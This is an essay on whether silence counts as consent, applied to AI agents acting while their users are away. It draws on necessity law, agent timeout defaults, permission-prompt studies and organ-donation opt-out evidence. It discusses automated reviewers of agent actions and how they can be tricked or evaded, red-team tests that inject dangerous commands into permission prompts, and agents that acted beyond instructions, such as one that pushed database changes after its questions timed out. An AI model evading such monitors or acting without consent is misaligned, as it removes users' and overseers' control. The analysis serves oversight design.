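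Textbooks often illustrate the rule with *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874), but the case fits the four conditions badly because the horse's owner could be reached throughout. The horse arrived late at night at Sandy station with nobody there to meet it, and the railway company put it in a livery stable. Its owner, Swaffield, would give instructions only if the company accepted responsibility for all the costs. After four months the company sent the horse to his farm and successfully sued him for the stable bill. In the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), Lord Sumption pointed out that in *Swaffield* there was "no emergency and no agency". The company recovered its costs because it still had a duty to look after the horse after the journey ended.

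*B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (Lloyd's Law Reports, 1920) concerns a carrier's right to sell perishable goods. Bad weather delayed Springer's tomatoes on their way from Jersey to London, and then a strike held them up at Weymouth. Some had begun to rot when the railway company sold the whole load locally. The company was probably right that the tomatoes would not have reached London in good condition, but it had to pay Springer damages because it had a duty to contact him before the sale, could have done so, and did not try.

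A dispute over a cargo of wheat shows what someone may do when the owner doesn't reply. After the *Winson* ran onto a reef in the South China Sea, salvors took the wheat to warehouses in Manila. They wrote to the owners' lawyers asking them to collect it, and got no answer. The owners later refused to pay part of the storage bill and argued that they had never been out of contact. As the UK Supreme Court explains, the House of Lords held in 1981 that the strict condition that the owner can't be contacted applies when someone commits the owner to a contract with an outsider. Someone who already has a duty to care for the goods can recover the cost of doing so if the owner has merely failed to give instructions.

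That distinction is useful for AI agents because it separates keeping something safe from making new commitments in the owner's name. The American case *Dale v. Brinckerhoff* sets a similar limit. The owner of a machine had not collected it, and the court thought that even if the people holding it had notified him, they could only have stored it safely at his expense.

English judges have been wary of going further and rewarding strangers who help uninvited. Lord Justice Bowen said in 1886 that "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs". Many civil-law countries are more generous. They inherited the Roman doctrine of *negotiorum gestio* (managing another person's affairs without instructions), which Lord Goff traced to householders who were away for a long time. Under this doctrine, a neighbour who props up an absent man's collapsing house can claim his costs, even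 if the house later burns down. But the Roman jurist Labeo thought that if the owner had given the house up because he could not afford to repair it, the helper had only burdened him.

The modern German version is the most useful model for an AI agent. Under sections 677 to 683 of the German Civil Code, the helper must act in the other person's interests and in line with her actual or presumed wishes. He must tell her as soon as he can, then wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous.

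None of these rules treats silence as consent. If a storm had cut the telegraph line to Jersey, so that the railway company could not ask Springer, its case for selling his tomatoes would have been stronger. If the wheat had been safe in its owners' barn when they left the same letter unanswered, their silence would have given the salvors no right to touch it. In each case the need for the act justifies it, and that need is judged by what the owner or patient is known to want. Silence matters only because it may show that nobody can ask that person in time, or that the person has given no contrary instruction.

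### A leaked key at two in the morning

Suppose a woman who runs an online shop asks an AI agent to tidy the shop's public code overnight. At ten past two, the agent finds an access key (a long password that programs use) in one of the files. The key opens the cloud account where the shop runs. She has already given the agent access to that account for this kind of work, and it sees that 40 large machines started up there 25 minutes ago, in a country where she has never rented any. They cost £400 an hour, and her usual bill is £60 a month. The agent texts her, emails her and rings her emergency number, but she doesn't answer.

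If the agent waits until she wakes at seven, she will owe nearly £2,000 more, and whoever has the key may have copied her customers' records. The agent has a real need to act, and it has tried to reach her. It should also try to contact anyone better placed to act, such as her business partner or the cloud company's security desk.

If they don't answer either, the agent may switch off the key and pause the 40 machines. If she rented the machines herself, she can reverse both steps in a minute. The agent should first check whether the shop uses the same key, because switching it off might then close the shop for the night. Stopping a thief is probably worth a few lost sales, but the agent should tell her that it made that choice.

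Other steps might be just as sensible, but they can wait, as the sterilisation in *Murray v McMurchy* could have waited. The agent should not delete the machines, which may hold evidence, write to her customers about a theft it has not confirmed, or sign her up for a security service. If she had never given it access to the cloud account, it should not log in with the leaked key, even to help, because other people cannot distinguish an intruder from an agent that uses any password it finds when it thinks the cause is good.

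A runaway bill is a less clear case when no key has leaked. If the expensive machines are running a job that she started herself at six in the evening, the cause may be a programming mistake or a deadline. Pausing the job could ruin a night's work. The agent should leave it running and keep trying to reach her, unless she has set a spending limit. With a limit, the agent would know what she wants, and her original instruction might already cover the pause.

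Her instructions can also forbid the rescue. If she has written "never change anything in the cloud account, whatever happens", the agent should leave the key alone, much as Shulman should have followed the card. "Don't touch the cloud account" is harder to interpret, since she may have been thinking only of the tidying. But the agent would be guessing, and she can dispute a large bill with the cloud company, so the agent should keep calling.

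The agent's emergency permission lasts only while the danger continues and nobody can reach her. It should try her again at intervals, and once she replies it should make no further changes unless she approves them. If she is still silent at noon, the machines can stay paused, but her ten hours of silence do not permit the agent to do anything it could not do at two. If she turns out to be in hospital for a month, somebody with authority over the business should take over. Lord Goff allowed carers to do more for people who would be unable to answer for a long time, but an agent that knows only the shop's code is seldom the best choice to run the shop.

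The AI should report its actions immediately, in the place where she will look first and not just in a log. She needs to know what it found, whom it tried to contact, what it changed and how to undo the changes. The AI should also list what it left undone, including any customer records that may be at risk, and state how sure it is that there was a theft. The report should not describe her as having approved anything.

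### Who decides that it is an emergency

In this example the agent decided for itself that the danger was serious enough to act on. A power like that tends to be used more and more widely, because whoever holds it also decides when it applies.

English hospitals had a power of this kind over patients who could not consent but did not resist. In 1997 a hospital admitted Mr L, an autistic man who was unable to speak, without using the statutory procedure for detaining people. In *R v Bournewood Community and Mental Health Trust ex parte L*, the hospital trust argued that he did not need to consent to admission as long as he did not dissent, and that necessity justified his treatment. The House of Lords ruled for the trust in 1998. But according to *In Re L (By His Next Friend GE)*, Lord Steyn warned that relying on necessity gave patients none of the statute's safeguards and left "effective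 and unqualified control" with the hospital's psychiatrists. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that the hospital had unlawfully deprived Mr L of his liberty, partly because of that lack of safeguards.

An honest and fairly accurate agent would still declare too many emergencies, because real ones are rare. Suppose one night in 500 brings a real emergency, and the agent always recognises it but also raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary nights. Over 500 nights it will declare about 11 emergencies, and about ten of them will be false. If it only pauses things, its user will be annoyed ten times and helped once, but if it deletes things, the ten mistakes could easily do more harm than the one correct response prevented.

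Other people can fake an emergency. A thief might warn the agent that a user's account is under attack and that it must copy her files to a "safe" address at once. An agent can also create the urgency itself, for example by starting to move a shop's records at midnight without first checking them for problems.

These are strong reasons to keep emergency powers small, but they don't show that an agent should have none. Under a total ban, it would have to let the bill grow all night even when it could pause the machines at almost no risk. It is better to limit the agent to steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, and to require a second opinion on anything more drastic. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in F's case. Everyone agreed that the operation was in her interests, yet the judges still thought that doctors should ask a court before sterilising anyone in her position, partly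 because they could not undo the operation. Lord Griffiths would have made it unlawful to go ahead without the court's approval.

An AI agent can rarely reach a judge at two in the morning, so it should normally wait for a human before taking a step it cannot undo. Its developer can check its judgment afterwards by counting how many of the emergencies it declared were real. A user can do the same with her own agent. If it wakes her three times in a month over bills she ran up on purpose, she has good reason to take away its power to declare emergencies.

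## The view that notice and a chance to object are enough

Under the fifth and most permissive position, an agent may act once it has given notice and the veto window has closed without an objection from its user. This applies even if the user did not agree to the arrangement beforehand and there is no emergency.

### Hours lost and requests ignored

Suppose a researcher starts an eight-hour job at ten in the evening and goes to bed. At ten past ten the agent asks which of two file formats she prefers. If it waits for her answer, it will have done only ten minutes of work by morning. If it has a half-hour veto window and goes ahead when she doesn't object, it loses only that half hour, and she can convert the files in the morning if it picked the wrong format. Most people in her position would prefer the veto window. Even *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, which explains how to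 turn that program's timer off, suggests a five-minute setting for readers who like the idea of a timer but want more time to answer.

Frequent questions also do harm, because people who get too many find ways to avoid them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe this happening at OpenAI. The company's programming agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox (a restricted area of the computer) and asks the user before it acts outside. Some users switched to a mode with no such limits, and others gave Codex standing permissions that covered nearly anything. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command that began with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

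Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports similar habits among Claude Code users. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

These habits are the best argument for the veto window. Requiring approval for every step protects only the people who leave that requirement switched on. If the alternative is an agent that tells its user nothing until it has finished, a notice that needs no answer at least gives her some chance to catch a mistake, and she has less reason to turn it off than she does with approval requests.

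The argument assumes that people who have a chance to stop a bad action will often take it. Engineers and psychologists were studying whether people do this in vehicles and aircraft long before language models existed.

### From approval to veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It introduced a well-known scale of ten levels of automation, ranging from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. At level five, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six, it chooses an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it. At level seven, it acts and then reports what it did.

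Levels five and six work almost identically while the human is watching and answers promptly. When she is away, a level-five machine does nothing, while a level-six machine does everything it proposed. A developer who sets the timeout rule to "proceed" therefore moves the agent from level five to level six. If the user finds the notice only after the window has closed, the agent is in practice at level seven. Level six also requires "plenty of time" to object, and 60 seconds is rarely enough.

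Aviation researchers call the level-five arrangement management by consent. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well professionals make decisions under it in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios and decide whether to approve actions the aircraft's automation proposed. They varied the time pressure, the display design and the type of hidden conflict. Their earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), separates conflicts over goals from conflicts over implementation, where the goal is fine but the automation is about to pursue it in an unsuitable way.

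The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts. Olson's doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), concludes that they therefore failed to make informed and accurate decisions about the machine's proposals. They did particularly badly on conflicts over implementation, which users of AI agents face frequently. For example, a user who has asked for a tidy code repository may see that a command will tidy it but miss that it will also overwrite her colleagues' work.

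Under management by exception, the level-six arrangement, the machine acts unless a human steps in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would deal only with the exceptions. They taught the rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, then had them resolve a series of imagined incidents together. The controllers faced a double bind. Stepping in early was appealing, but it held up traffic, which made it hard to justify, and it was hard to fit into their workload. Stepping in late was just as difficult.

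A veto window can leave an agent's user with the same problem. When the agent announces that it will reorganise a database, she has no particular reason to stop it. By the time the first error appears, the agent may have changed half the tables, and stopping it could be worse than letting it finish.

People also notice less when they only watch. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* summarises a 2001 experiment in which Metzger and Parasuraman had controllers either manage simulated traffic or only monitor it. In heavy traffic, the monitors took almost twice as long to detect a conflict.

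Pilots and controllers have training that most users lack, and watching the machine is part of their job. An agent's user is usually busy with something else, so she may well do worse. But the developer can often give her hours to think, where a pilot has seconds.

### What happens when time runs out

Developers of agent software have chosen very different timeout rules. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* is a manual for agents that work with factory equipment, and Agno's *Timeout* is for programmers building agents with its toolkit. The evidence for how the code editor Cursor behaves comes from complaints and replies on its user forum. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) describes a 60-second timer in Codex, but it is a column that staff at the software vendor Aident publish under a pen name, so it is weaker evidence than a manual. OpenClaw, another agent program, provides a contrast.

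| Product and request | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ: action that needs review | 5 minutes by default | The agent runs the action, unless the customer has chosen "skip" or "reject" |
| Agno: step that needs review | No limit by default | If the developer sets a limit, the program cancels the workflow unless the developer has chosen "approve" or "skip" |
| Cursor: request to change mode | 15 seconds | The agent learns that the user rejected the change |
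| Cursor: planning questions, as users reported in early and mid-2026 | Not stated | The agent carries on without the answers |
| Codex: question in Plan mode, as Mercer reports | 60 seconds, if the question has a time limit | Codex picks an answer itself |
| OpenClaw: approval of a delegated call | 10 minutes | The call fails |

By default, HiveMQ treats silence as approval after five minutes, while Agno waits for a response. Their advice is similar, however. Agno recommends automatic approval only for low-risk work where delay would cause problems. HiveMQ recommends requiring explicit approval for stopping a production line, deleting records or writing to customers, and setting such actions to "reject" if the time runs out. The defaults matter most to users who have not thought about what should happen when they don't respond.

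HiveMQ warns that under its own default, requests can expire overnight before anyone sees them. It suggests alerting someone on call or running the agent only in staffed hours. It also allows a short timer that ends in "continue", but only for actions that "tolerate an unapproved run". "Unapproved" is accurate, because a five-minute veto window in an empty factory gives nobody a chance to object and only delays the action.

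The wording of the notice also matters. In one of Agno's examples, the reviewer sees "Review the draft (auto-approves in 5 minutes)", so she knows what will happen if she doesn't respond, and when. In one of HiveMQ's examples, an agent that is still waiting to change a setting writes that it has already adjusted it and asks, "Was this appropriate?" A worker would reasonably think the change had already been made, and might see no need to hurry.

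Cursor has treated silence as a refusal in one place and let the agent continue in another. In *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, a user had told the agent to work in Plan mode, where it drafts a plan before writing any code. The switch still needed his approval, but he was looking at another program, and after 15 seconds Cursor told the agent that he had rejected it. Treating silence as a refusal is usually cautious, but here it cancelled a safeguard the user had asked for. A developer has to consider what each answer would lead to before deciding which one is safe.

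The other Cursor complaints concern questions that the agent asks while planning. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user wrote in early 2026 that they had let some questions expire, and the agent then built the plan and tried to push changes to a database. Cursor called this a known issue, so the company had not intended it. As a workaround, it suggested answering before the time ran out.

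By June, according to a reply in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, Cursor had removed the timer from these questions, so they would wait as long as necessary. The user who had complained then tested this by leaving the questions alone, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without confirming it. The questions timed out in all three cases, and the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". Cursor's staff said this should no longer happen and passed the cases to their engineers.

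The reported Codex timer raises a different problem, because the model that asks the question also seems to decide whether to put a time limit on it. Mercer explains that the limit is an optional field the model can fill in. In OpenClaw, by contrast, the model cannot change the ten minutes a person has to approve a delegated call. Mercer advises Codex users to tell the model to leave the field empty. Some users found that this worked, but others still saw countdowns. Mercer also provides a small script that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen. At the end of July 2026, a request for a proper off switch was still open.

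These programs also give the agent different accounts of what happened when nobody answers. One agent is told that the user rejected a change, another is told that she skipped the questions, and HiveMQ's agent acts as if a person had approved. None of these accounts is true, and they may cause mistakes later. For example, an agent that believes the user chose to skip a question may conclude that she doesn't care about the subject. It would be more accurate to record that nobody replied.

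The same problem affects the records companies keep for regulators. For actions that require a recorded human decision, HiveMQ recommends "reject" because a timeout is then recorded as a refusal. The action does not run, which is what matters most, but a manager reading the log later could think someone had considered the request and turned it down.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

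In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic suspects that many people are also clicking without reading. It published the figure when it announced that auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, would become the default for many users.

To compare human review with the automated check, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937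 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed level. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, though, because even early in a session the testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to a machine that wasn't theirs. If so, a developer who only reduces the number of prompts will still get a lot of careless approvals.

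The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 with the check alone. This is awkward for the strict position, which relies on an expressed yes, because most of these testers did express one and it protected almost nobody.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to justify a change it was about to make. The testers were also not working on their own code, and people may read more carefully when their own customer records are at risk. Anthropic's figures from real use partly address that last point. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the people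 in the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

The studies of pilots, which are independent of both AI companies, also found that people often approve actions they have not properly understood. They did not compare the pilots with an automated reviewer, so they support only the first half of Anthropic's case.

### Why careless approval does not make silence a yes

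A defender of the veto window could argue from these figures that people approve nearly everything and miss most of the dangers they are shown. On this view, waiting for their approval adds little safety, so the agent may as well go ahead unless they object.

The figures support the claim that a quick click on a permission prompt adds little safety. But Anthropic compared those clicks with an automated check that blocks commands, and a timer doesn't block anything. The comparison is a good reason to replace the clicks with such a check, but not to let an action go ahead because nobody objected in time.

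A veto window would probably have let through at least as many of the dangerous commands. A tester who looked at one and saw nothing wrong with it would have had no reason to veto it. A veto window does worse when some users are away. Suppose agents propose 1,000 dangerous commands, half of them to users who are away, and users who are present stop 14%, about the rate in the study. If the agents need a yes, 430 of the commands run. With a veto window, 930 run, because the 500 sent to absent users also go ahead.

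This calculation assumes that people pay as much attention to a notice as to a prompt. They might pay more if they saw five notices a day instead of 80 prompts, or less because they can keep working without responding to a notice. Anthropic's study did not test either possibility.

The 97% approval rate is also weak evidence that silent users agree. Anthropic takes it partly as a sign that people click by reflex, and the more clicks are reflexes, the weaker the evidence they provide of what users want. A defender of the veto window therefore cannot fully rely on the same clicks to show both that users are fatigued and that nearly all of them agree. The rate also does not show what users want when they have stopped to think, or what absent users would have said, since every click came from someone who was present.

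Some people who let a veto window close without objecting do give tacit consent, like the directors in Simmons's boardroom example. But the fifth position is flawed because it gives the agent the same permission even when the user never saw the notice.

### A second model in place of the user

Automated review also weakens the practical case for the veto window, because it leaves people far fewer questions to answer. OpenAI's version for Codex, called Auto-review, sends each request to act outside the sandbox to a separate agent, which approves or refuses it based on the user's intentions, the security rules and the likely effects.

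Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where it needs no approval. With manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask a person only three times. Overall, Codex stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

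OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample from its own staff's work. The company compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, and it uses the figure to measure convenience. The figure doesn't measure how often the reviewer stops something harmful. To test safety, OpenAI used artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had been overeager, for example by weakening security settings or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of the actions in one set of prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. When OpenAI included attacks that destroy or tamper with data, the refusal rate fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considered most of the extra misses too minor to matter.

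Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. People and programs that tried to trick the reviewer sometimes succeeded. The reviewer also sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look innocent. Anthropic has similar reservations about auto mode and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

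OpenAI describes Auto-review in its documentation as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer judges whether a command is safe enough and fits what the user asked for, regardless of how long the user has been silent. Approval is only that judgment, so any permission still has to come from the user. If the reviewer refuses a command, Codex must find a much safer approach or stop and ask the user.

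Anthropic gave users notice and a chance to object when it made auto mode the default. It announced on 7 August that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had not chosen a default would see a notice in the program and move to auto mode automatically, and they could switch back with a keyboard shortcut. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, so that their administrators had time to review the change.

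This was much fairer than the unannounced timer of July, because users had a week's notice, a message on the screen and an easy way to refuse. But some of the people who moved to auto mode will still have closed the message without reading it, for the same reason they approve commands without reading them, so the company can't say that they all agreed, even though it told them.

### Fewer and weightier questions

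When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for permission prompts. A plan usually describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, so users can tell whether it is what they want without interpreting a shell command. They may reject a plan for reasons of taste, and the figure doesn't show that they would notice a harmful step later in the plan. But it does suggest that they read plans and think about them. Developers who want meaningful approvals should therefore ask users to approve the plan and leave most single commands to an automated check.

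The same figure is a strong argument against letting an agent start on a plan because the time to respond has run out. If users who don't answer resemble those who do, then about two times in five, an agent that starts on an unanswered plan will do work its user would have rejected. The Cursor user was right to expect the agent to stop when the planning questions expired.

Veto windows are much easier to defend for small, reversible steps, but an automated reviewer can approve most of those without notifying the user. That leaves a fairly narrow group of choices, such as the researcher's file format, where little is at stake and only the user knows what she prefers. For these, a good notice would state which option the agent will choose and when. Any reply, even a half-typed one, should stop the countdown so that nobody loses an answer as Cursor's user did. Afterwards, the agent should tell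 the user which choice it made and how to change it.

Developers can also reduce the time an agent loses while waiting for an answer. Daniel Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) describes a test version of Codex in which a question stays open at the side of the screen while the agent does other work. The user can answer several questions in any order, or skip one. A new question shows a countdown, but the countdown disappears when the user opens the question or starts to type, so people who need time to think about their answer don't run out of it.

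This arrangement works as long as the agent has something to do that does not depend on the answer. In Vaughan's example, the agent has renamed part of a program and asks whether other software must still be able to use the old name. While it waits, it can update the documentation or run tests. If it removes the old name before she replies, it has made the decision it asked her to make.

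## Whether people who do not object agree: evidence from organ donation

A veto window is much easier to defend if people who say nothing usually agree. Anthropic's approval figures cover only people who answered, so organ donation provides better evidence. Many countries count adults as willing to donate organs after death unless they have objected. When a government switches to this opt-out default, researchers can compare what happened before and after.

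### At the bedside in Wales, England and Spain

Wales switched to deemed consent on 1 December 2015. The Human Tissue Authority's *Code of Practice on the Human Transplantation (Wales) Act 2013* (2023) describes the rule for hospital staff. If an adult who lived in Wales dies there without having made a decision about donation, the law treats her as having consented. The rule excludes children, people who had lived in Wales for less than a year, and people who, for a significant period before they died, lacked the mental capacity to understand it. People can record a yes or a no on the Organ Donor Register, or name someone to decide for them. A refusal mentioned only to a friend can also count.

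A specialist nurse checks the register and asks the family what the patient wanted. The nurse can't rely on deemed consent if a relative or an old friend has evidence that would convince a reasonable person that the patient did not want to donate. Relatives who simply dislike the idea have no legal veto, but the nurse may still call off the donation if they object, because the law permits donation in these cases without requiring it.

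England followed in May 2020 with a similar law. In Wales, if a patient had no family to speak for them, staff could lawfully go ahead once they established that the patient met the conditions. The Human Tissue Authority's *Code F* (2023), which covers England and Northern Ireland, says that staff in England should not, because of a promise to Parliament and the risk to public confidence. English hospitals are therefore not supposed to rely on silence alone, since someone who knew the patient must have had a chance to speak. Deemed consent also covers only the usual kinds of transplant, so research and rare or new kinds of transplant need express consent.

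Spain has had an opt-out law since 1979, but it works differently than its wording suggests. In *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, Rees, Mclaughlin and colleagues (2024) compared Spanish and English documents and checked their interpretation with hospital staff. Spain has no donor register. People can record their wishes in a witnessed document with legal force, but few do, because they know the hospital will ask their families. A transplant coordinator asks the family whether the patient would have been willing to help others, and a relative has to sign a form. If the family is divided, the coordinator doesn't proceed.

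In 2022 Spain had 46.7 deceased donors per million people and England had 20.1. Treating silence as consent can't explain much of the difference, since a relative in Spain normally expressly agrees to the donation. Spain also has more intensive care beds per person, and its hospitals admit some dying patients to intensive care specifically so that they can become donors.

### What a default does to the record

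In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. They told one group that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42% chose to donate. They told a second group that residents were donors unless they opted out, and 82% stayed on as donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% said yes. Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the gap between the first two groups.

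Johnson and Goldstein also compared 11 European countries. On average, 98% of people counted as consenting in the seven opt-out countries, compared with about 15% in the four opt-in countries (summarised in Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024, *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*).

The 15% is the share of people who had agreed to donate, while the 98% is the share who had not objected. A country could move most of the way from one figure to the other as soon as it changed its law, even if none of its citizens changed their minds.

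Defaults have similar effects on many other choices. According to Columbia Business School, a 2019 meta-analysis by Jon Jachimowicz, Shannon Duncan, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. When there were two options, people picked the preselected one about 27 percent more. The results varied a lot. Several studies found no clear effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

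Jachimowicz and his colleagues found that defaults had larger effects where people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A woman who leaves a box alone because she thinks experts recommend it has a reason for her choice. But she might have followed the opposite recommendation just as readily, so her silence is better evidence of whom she trusts than of what she wants.

### Whether more people become donors

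Johnson and Goldstein found a much smaller difference when they looked at actual donations. They estimated that from 1991 to 2001, opt-out countries had about 16.4 donors per million people and opt-in countries had 14.1, after adjusting for differences in education, religion and transplant services. That is an increase of roughly 16%, which would still save many lives if the default caused it. But countries differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as how much people trust their hospitals.

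Dallacker and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by studying Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to opt-out, using records up to 2022. The odds of donation were already rising by about 2.7% a year, and the switch made no visible difference to that trend. Their best estimate was that switching lowered the odds by 1.7%, with a margin of error that ran from a small rise to a somewhat larger fall. They could include only five of the 39 opt-out countries they identified, mostly because the others had switched before good records began. A success in one of the five might also not show up in the average.

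Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum reviewed the evidence in *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) and read it a little more favourably, though they too treated presumed consent as one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that the earlier before-and-after studies did not allow for trends that would have continued anyway. In *Crowding out effects of opt out defaults* (2025), Güntürkün and colleagues looked at countries that switched to presumed consent between 2000 and 2023 and found a small average rise in deceased donors, which could have been due to chance.

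The Welsh results depend on the period studied. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation* reports on all 205 potential donors in the law's first 18 months. Staff obtained consent in 61% of these cases, up from a low of 45.8% in 2014/15. But consent also rose in the rest of the United Kingdom, from 58.6% to 63.1%, without a new law. Of the 46 cases that relied on deemed consent, 28 ended in consent, about the same share as overall.

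The results were better after three years. By then, according to *Changing to an Opt Out System for Organ Donation* (2022), consent was twice as likely in Wales as in England. Donors rose from 18.0 to 28.9 per million in Wales and from 20.0 to 24.3 in England. This is the best result for the opt-out default in the British evidence, and it encouraged supporters of the English law.

In *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, McLaughlin and Mays (2024) summarise a government-commissioned evaluation of England's law. They found no rise in consent and gave several reasons. The law took effect at the height of the pandemic, the health service kept its old forms and procedures, and the public never understood the new rule. The law also tried to respect both the patient's decision and the family's power to override it, which left staff with a confused system.

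*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of English families who consented when staff approached them fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, the lowest in more than a decade. The commissioned evaluation concluded that the law probably did not cause the decline. Public opinion of the health service fell sharply over the same period, which may partly explain it. When staff had only deemed consent to rely on, fewer than half of families agreed to donation.

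Relatives seem to doubt that silence means yes. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a presumed wish to donate to be weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. Many English families thought the decision was theirs. In 2025 a British working group advised staff not to bring up the law with grieving relatives, partly because doing so might make them resist.

### What the silent people wanted

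A default can therefore greatly change how many people are recorded as consenting while leaving the number of donations almost unchanged, and neither result shows what the silent people wanted. Donations may fail to rise because hospitals are short of beds or nurses. Family refusals are also poor evidence of what the dead person wanted. A widow may say no because the English process can take many hours and she wants to go home, even if her husband would gladly have donated.

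The strongest evidence for presuming consent comes from the group in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment that had to choose without a default. In that group, 79% agreed to be donors, almost as many as remained donors under the opt-out rule. If the silent public resembles that group, most people who don't object do agree. But the participants were answering a hypothetical question online, and their answers had no consequences.

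Under a law that took effect in July 2020, the Netherlands invited every adult to register a choice about organ donation and recorded anyone who did not respond as having "no objection". Jansen and colleagues report that by January 2026, 34% had registered a yes and 31% a no, 11% had left the decision to their relatives or a chosen person, and 24% were recorded as having "no objection".

Hospital figures suggest that many people who had not registered a choice objected to donation. When staff in Dutch intensive care units checked the registrations of potential donors in 2017, 52% had no entry, 24% had said yes and 16% had said no. In 2025, only 6% had no entry, 28% had said yes, 39% had said no and about 20% were in the new "no objection" group. The share who had said no rose by 23 percentage points as the share with no entry fell by 46.

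These were different patients in different years, and some people may have turned against donation during the pandemic. The rule also affects who replies, because once silence counts as permission, objectors have a strong reason to fill in the form and willing people have little. The Dutch who still haven't answered may therefore be more willing than the old silent group was. This supports the opt-out side, but only if objectors know about the rule and how to reply.

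In England, only 4% of residents have registered a refusal. This is probably because many who would say no if asked have never got round to registering, though it's possible that the English are far keener on donation than the Dutch.

### The argument from fewer mistakes

When a patient dies without leaving instructions, the hospital must either take his organs or leave them, and either choice could go against what he wanted. In "The Case for Presumed Consent to Transplant Human Organs After Death" (1992), the philosopher Carl Cohen argued that the hospital should choose the policy that leads to fewer mistakes. He reasoned that most people favour donation, so presuming consent will be wrong less often than presuming refusal.

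Suppose 100 people die without recording a decision, and 70 of them would have wanted to donate. Under an opt-in system, doctors take no organs, which goes against the wishes of 70 people, whereas taking organs from all 100 would go against the wishes of 30. People who call the opt-in system neutral have to explain why it is acceptable to go against the wishes of the larger group.

The main reply is that Cohen's majority may not exist among people who have said nothing. In a 1993 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of organ donation, but only 28% had signed a donor card. People can approve of something, such as marathon running, without wanting to do it themselves.

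Many people who are willing to donate have also already said so, so they are not in the silent group. In England, about 40 in every 100 residents have registered a yes and four have registered a no, which leaves 56 who are silent. If 70 of the 100 are willing to donate, only 30 of the 56 silent people are, barely more than half. If 65 are willing, only 25 of the 56 are, and presuming consent would be wrong more often than right.

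Even if a clear majority are willing to donate, presuming consent can do more wrong overall than not presuming it. If 70 people are willing and 30 are not, presuming consent does more wrong when mistakenly removing an organ is more than about 2.3 times as bad as mistakenly failing to remove one.

In "Presumed Consent, Autonomy, and Organ Donation" (2004), Michael Gill argued that burying organs a person wished to give is as bad as taking organs she wished to keep. He accepted that doctors may not operate on a living patient just because she would probably agree, since respecting her means letting her decide about her own body. But a dead person can no longer make decisions, so in Gill's view respecting her means doing what she wanted, and doctors fail to do that in both cases.

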